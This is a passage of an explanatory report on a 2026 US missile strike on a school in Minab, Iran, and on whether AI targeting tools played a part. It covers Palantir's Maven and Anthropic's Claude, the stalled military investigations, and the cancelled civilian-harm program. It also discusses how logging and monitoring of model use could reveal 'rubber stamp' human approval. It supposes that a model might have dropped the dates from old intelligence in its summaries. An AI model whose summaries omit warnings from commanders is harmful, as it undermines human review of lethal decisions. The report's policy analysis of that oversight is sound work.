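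Investigators considered whether AI was to blame. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. In September, Outlook India reported Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. O'Connor, however, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes officials have given the press.

Both could be partly right. Maven might have passed on an outdated label as its designers intended, while the speed of the campaign discouraged officers from questioning it. But the pace alone does not explain the failure. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, yet if each check took 15 minutes, about ten officers working around the clock could check them all. The intelligence agencies also have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, who could have checked many targets before the war.

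The military has also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a target in Belgrade, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

#### What Anthropic could say about it

In June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and admitted that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". But he said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human had made the final decision. The Next Web objects that Amodei could not know this without knowing how the military had used Claude.

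The objection is fair, although Amodei may well be right. If commanders approved the strike despite warnings, as CNN's sources say, people did make the decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a human made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). But the best public evidence that the military respected Anthropic's limit comes from leaks to journalists.

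A human decision can also be a formality. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, warned that targeting could become so fast that officers act as a "rubber stamp". To judge whether that happened at Minab, Anthropic would need to know who reviewed the target, for how long and with what information.

### How the military investigates a strike

After a strike, the military normally carries out a three-stage "battle damage assessment". The first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. A serious incident can also lead to a separate investigation, with interviews, to determine who was at fault.

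| Review of the Minab strike | Who conducts it | Last known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two stages of the damage assessment | Military and intelligence staff | Finished within a week; indicated US responsibility |
| Third stage | Usually the Defense Intelligence Agency | Not ordered as of early July |
| Separate investigation | A general from outside CENTCOM | Sent to CENTCOM in April; findings unreleased on November 26 |
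| Inspector general inquiry | An inspector general | None publicly announced, as far as is known |
| Congressional inquiry | A committee | Members have demanded the findings; no committee report has appeared |

The sources who spoke to Cohen called the missing third stage unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One of them linked its absence to a similar assessment in 2025, which contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job. A US official instead said that the separate investigation replaced the third stage so that agencies involved in the strike would not review it. That reasoning has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data. But the agency could have analyzed the imagery while someone else determined fault.

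OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the separate investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The general was independent only until the report reached CENTCOM, the command whose officers had made the mistake. CENTCOM then let just a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed.

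On May 19 the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the department still called it ongoing, and an official explained that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

Members of Congress have had little more success than the public. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a new demand on July 13 from about two dozen Democratic senators for an unclassified account of what went wrong. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. That provision is in the defense bill that stalled on the Senate floor.

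The strike's investigators were also examining the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's work. The agency's inspector general began classified reviews of its targeting support in March, but any link between those reviews and the strike is speculation.

The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That judgment concerns the law of war, so Anthropic could not learn from it whether the military had kept to its contract.

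### The loss of the civilian-harm program

The Defense Department once had staff whose job was to prevent and study civilian deaths. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a program launched in 2022 that called for more thorough planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. Congress had also created a Pentagon office to prevent accidents like the one at Minab, according to OPB.

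The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, months before the Iran war. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. It is unclear how much of the office Congress created was still working when the strike happened.

A current map of civilian sites would probably have included the Minab school, which had been separate from the base for about a decade. Commanders who bypassed warnings in their own databases might have ignored the map as well. But the military would have had another group, the program's staff, with a reason to question the target before the strike and study the mistake afterward. Lewis argues that the biggest risk is that nobody checks a decision after a human or a machine makes it.

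### Why the government does not tell suppliers

The most obvious reason is secrecy. A record of what officers asked a model about Iranian sites could show an enemy what the United States knew, how it knew it and what it planned to hit next. Each company that receives such a record is another place it can leak from. The danger remained in November because the war with Iran was still going on.

Officials also object because commanders, not suppliers, are responsible for strikes. Military officials told Albergotti that suppliers have no role in dictating how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. After the Venezuela raid, they feared that a company that learned about one mission might try to restrict the next.

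Neither reason rules out sending a developer's cleared staff a short message, months after a strike, about whether a model helped select a particular site.

But the department is not close to giving such notices. Cohen reports that the Pentagon and CENTCOM have restricted even basic planning details that the military services used to share with each other. An official also described intense White House pressure to show that the war had gone well. Congress can't get the Minab findings, so a supplier has little chance of receiving them.

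### What a developer's own checks could have shown

Anthropic could have learned from a log or a cleared employee whether the military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid, and for what. The company would probably have found no breach, so the raid would have gone ahead in the same way. But with an agreed reporting channel, nobody at Anthropic would have needed to ask Palantir, and the Pentagon would have had less reason to suspect that the company secretly objected. That might have avoided some of the mistrust that followed.

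Software that searched prompts for forbidden uses would probably have missed the problem at Minab. A request to rank a naval building as a target would have looked like ordinary military work under Anthropic's terms, with a person making the final decision. The developer would have seen the same wrong label as the officers and, without recent satellite images, would have had no reason to think the building was a school.

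Full logs would have been more useful after the strike. They could have shown whether Claude had handled the site, whether it had received the warnings about old data, and whether it had left them out of a summary. The times of each recommendation and approval would also have helped Anthropic judge whether human oversight was real. If officers typically approved a target 20 seconds after the model suggested it, Anthropic could argue that the officers were approving targets without really reviewing them, while the department could reply that they had studied the sites for weeks beforehand.

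None of this would have saved the children in Minab. The strike came on the first day of the war, before anyone was likely to review the logs, and Anthropic could not block requests. Even a live warning from Claude might not have helped, because commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had.

The knowledge could have made later strikes safer. If Anthropic had seen in the logs that Claude dropped the dates from old intelligence, it could have trained the next version to put the dates first. It could also have told the department that the model was unsuitable for ranking targets until someone fixed the databases. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so a developer that knew about the failure could have proposed one. But Anthropic would have needed the information quickly, because the department was already moving Maven to other companies'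 models.
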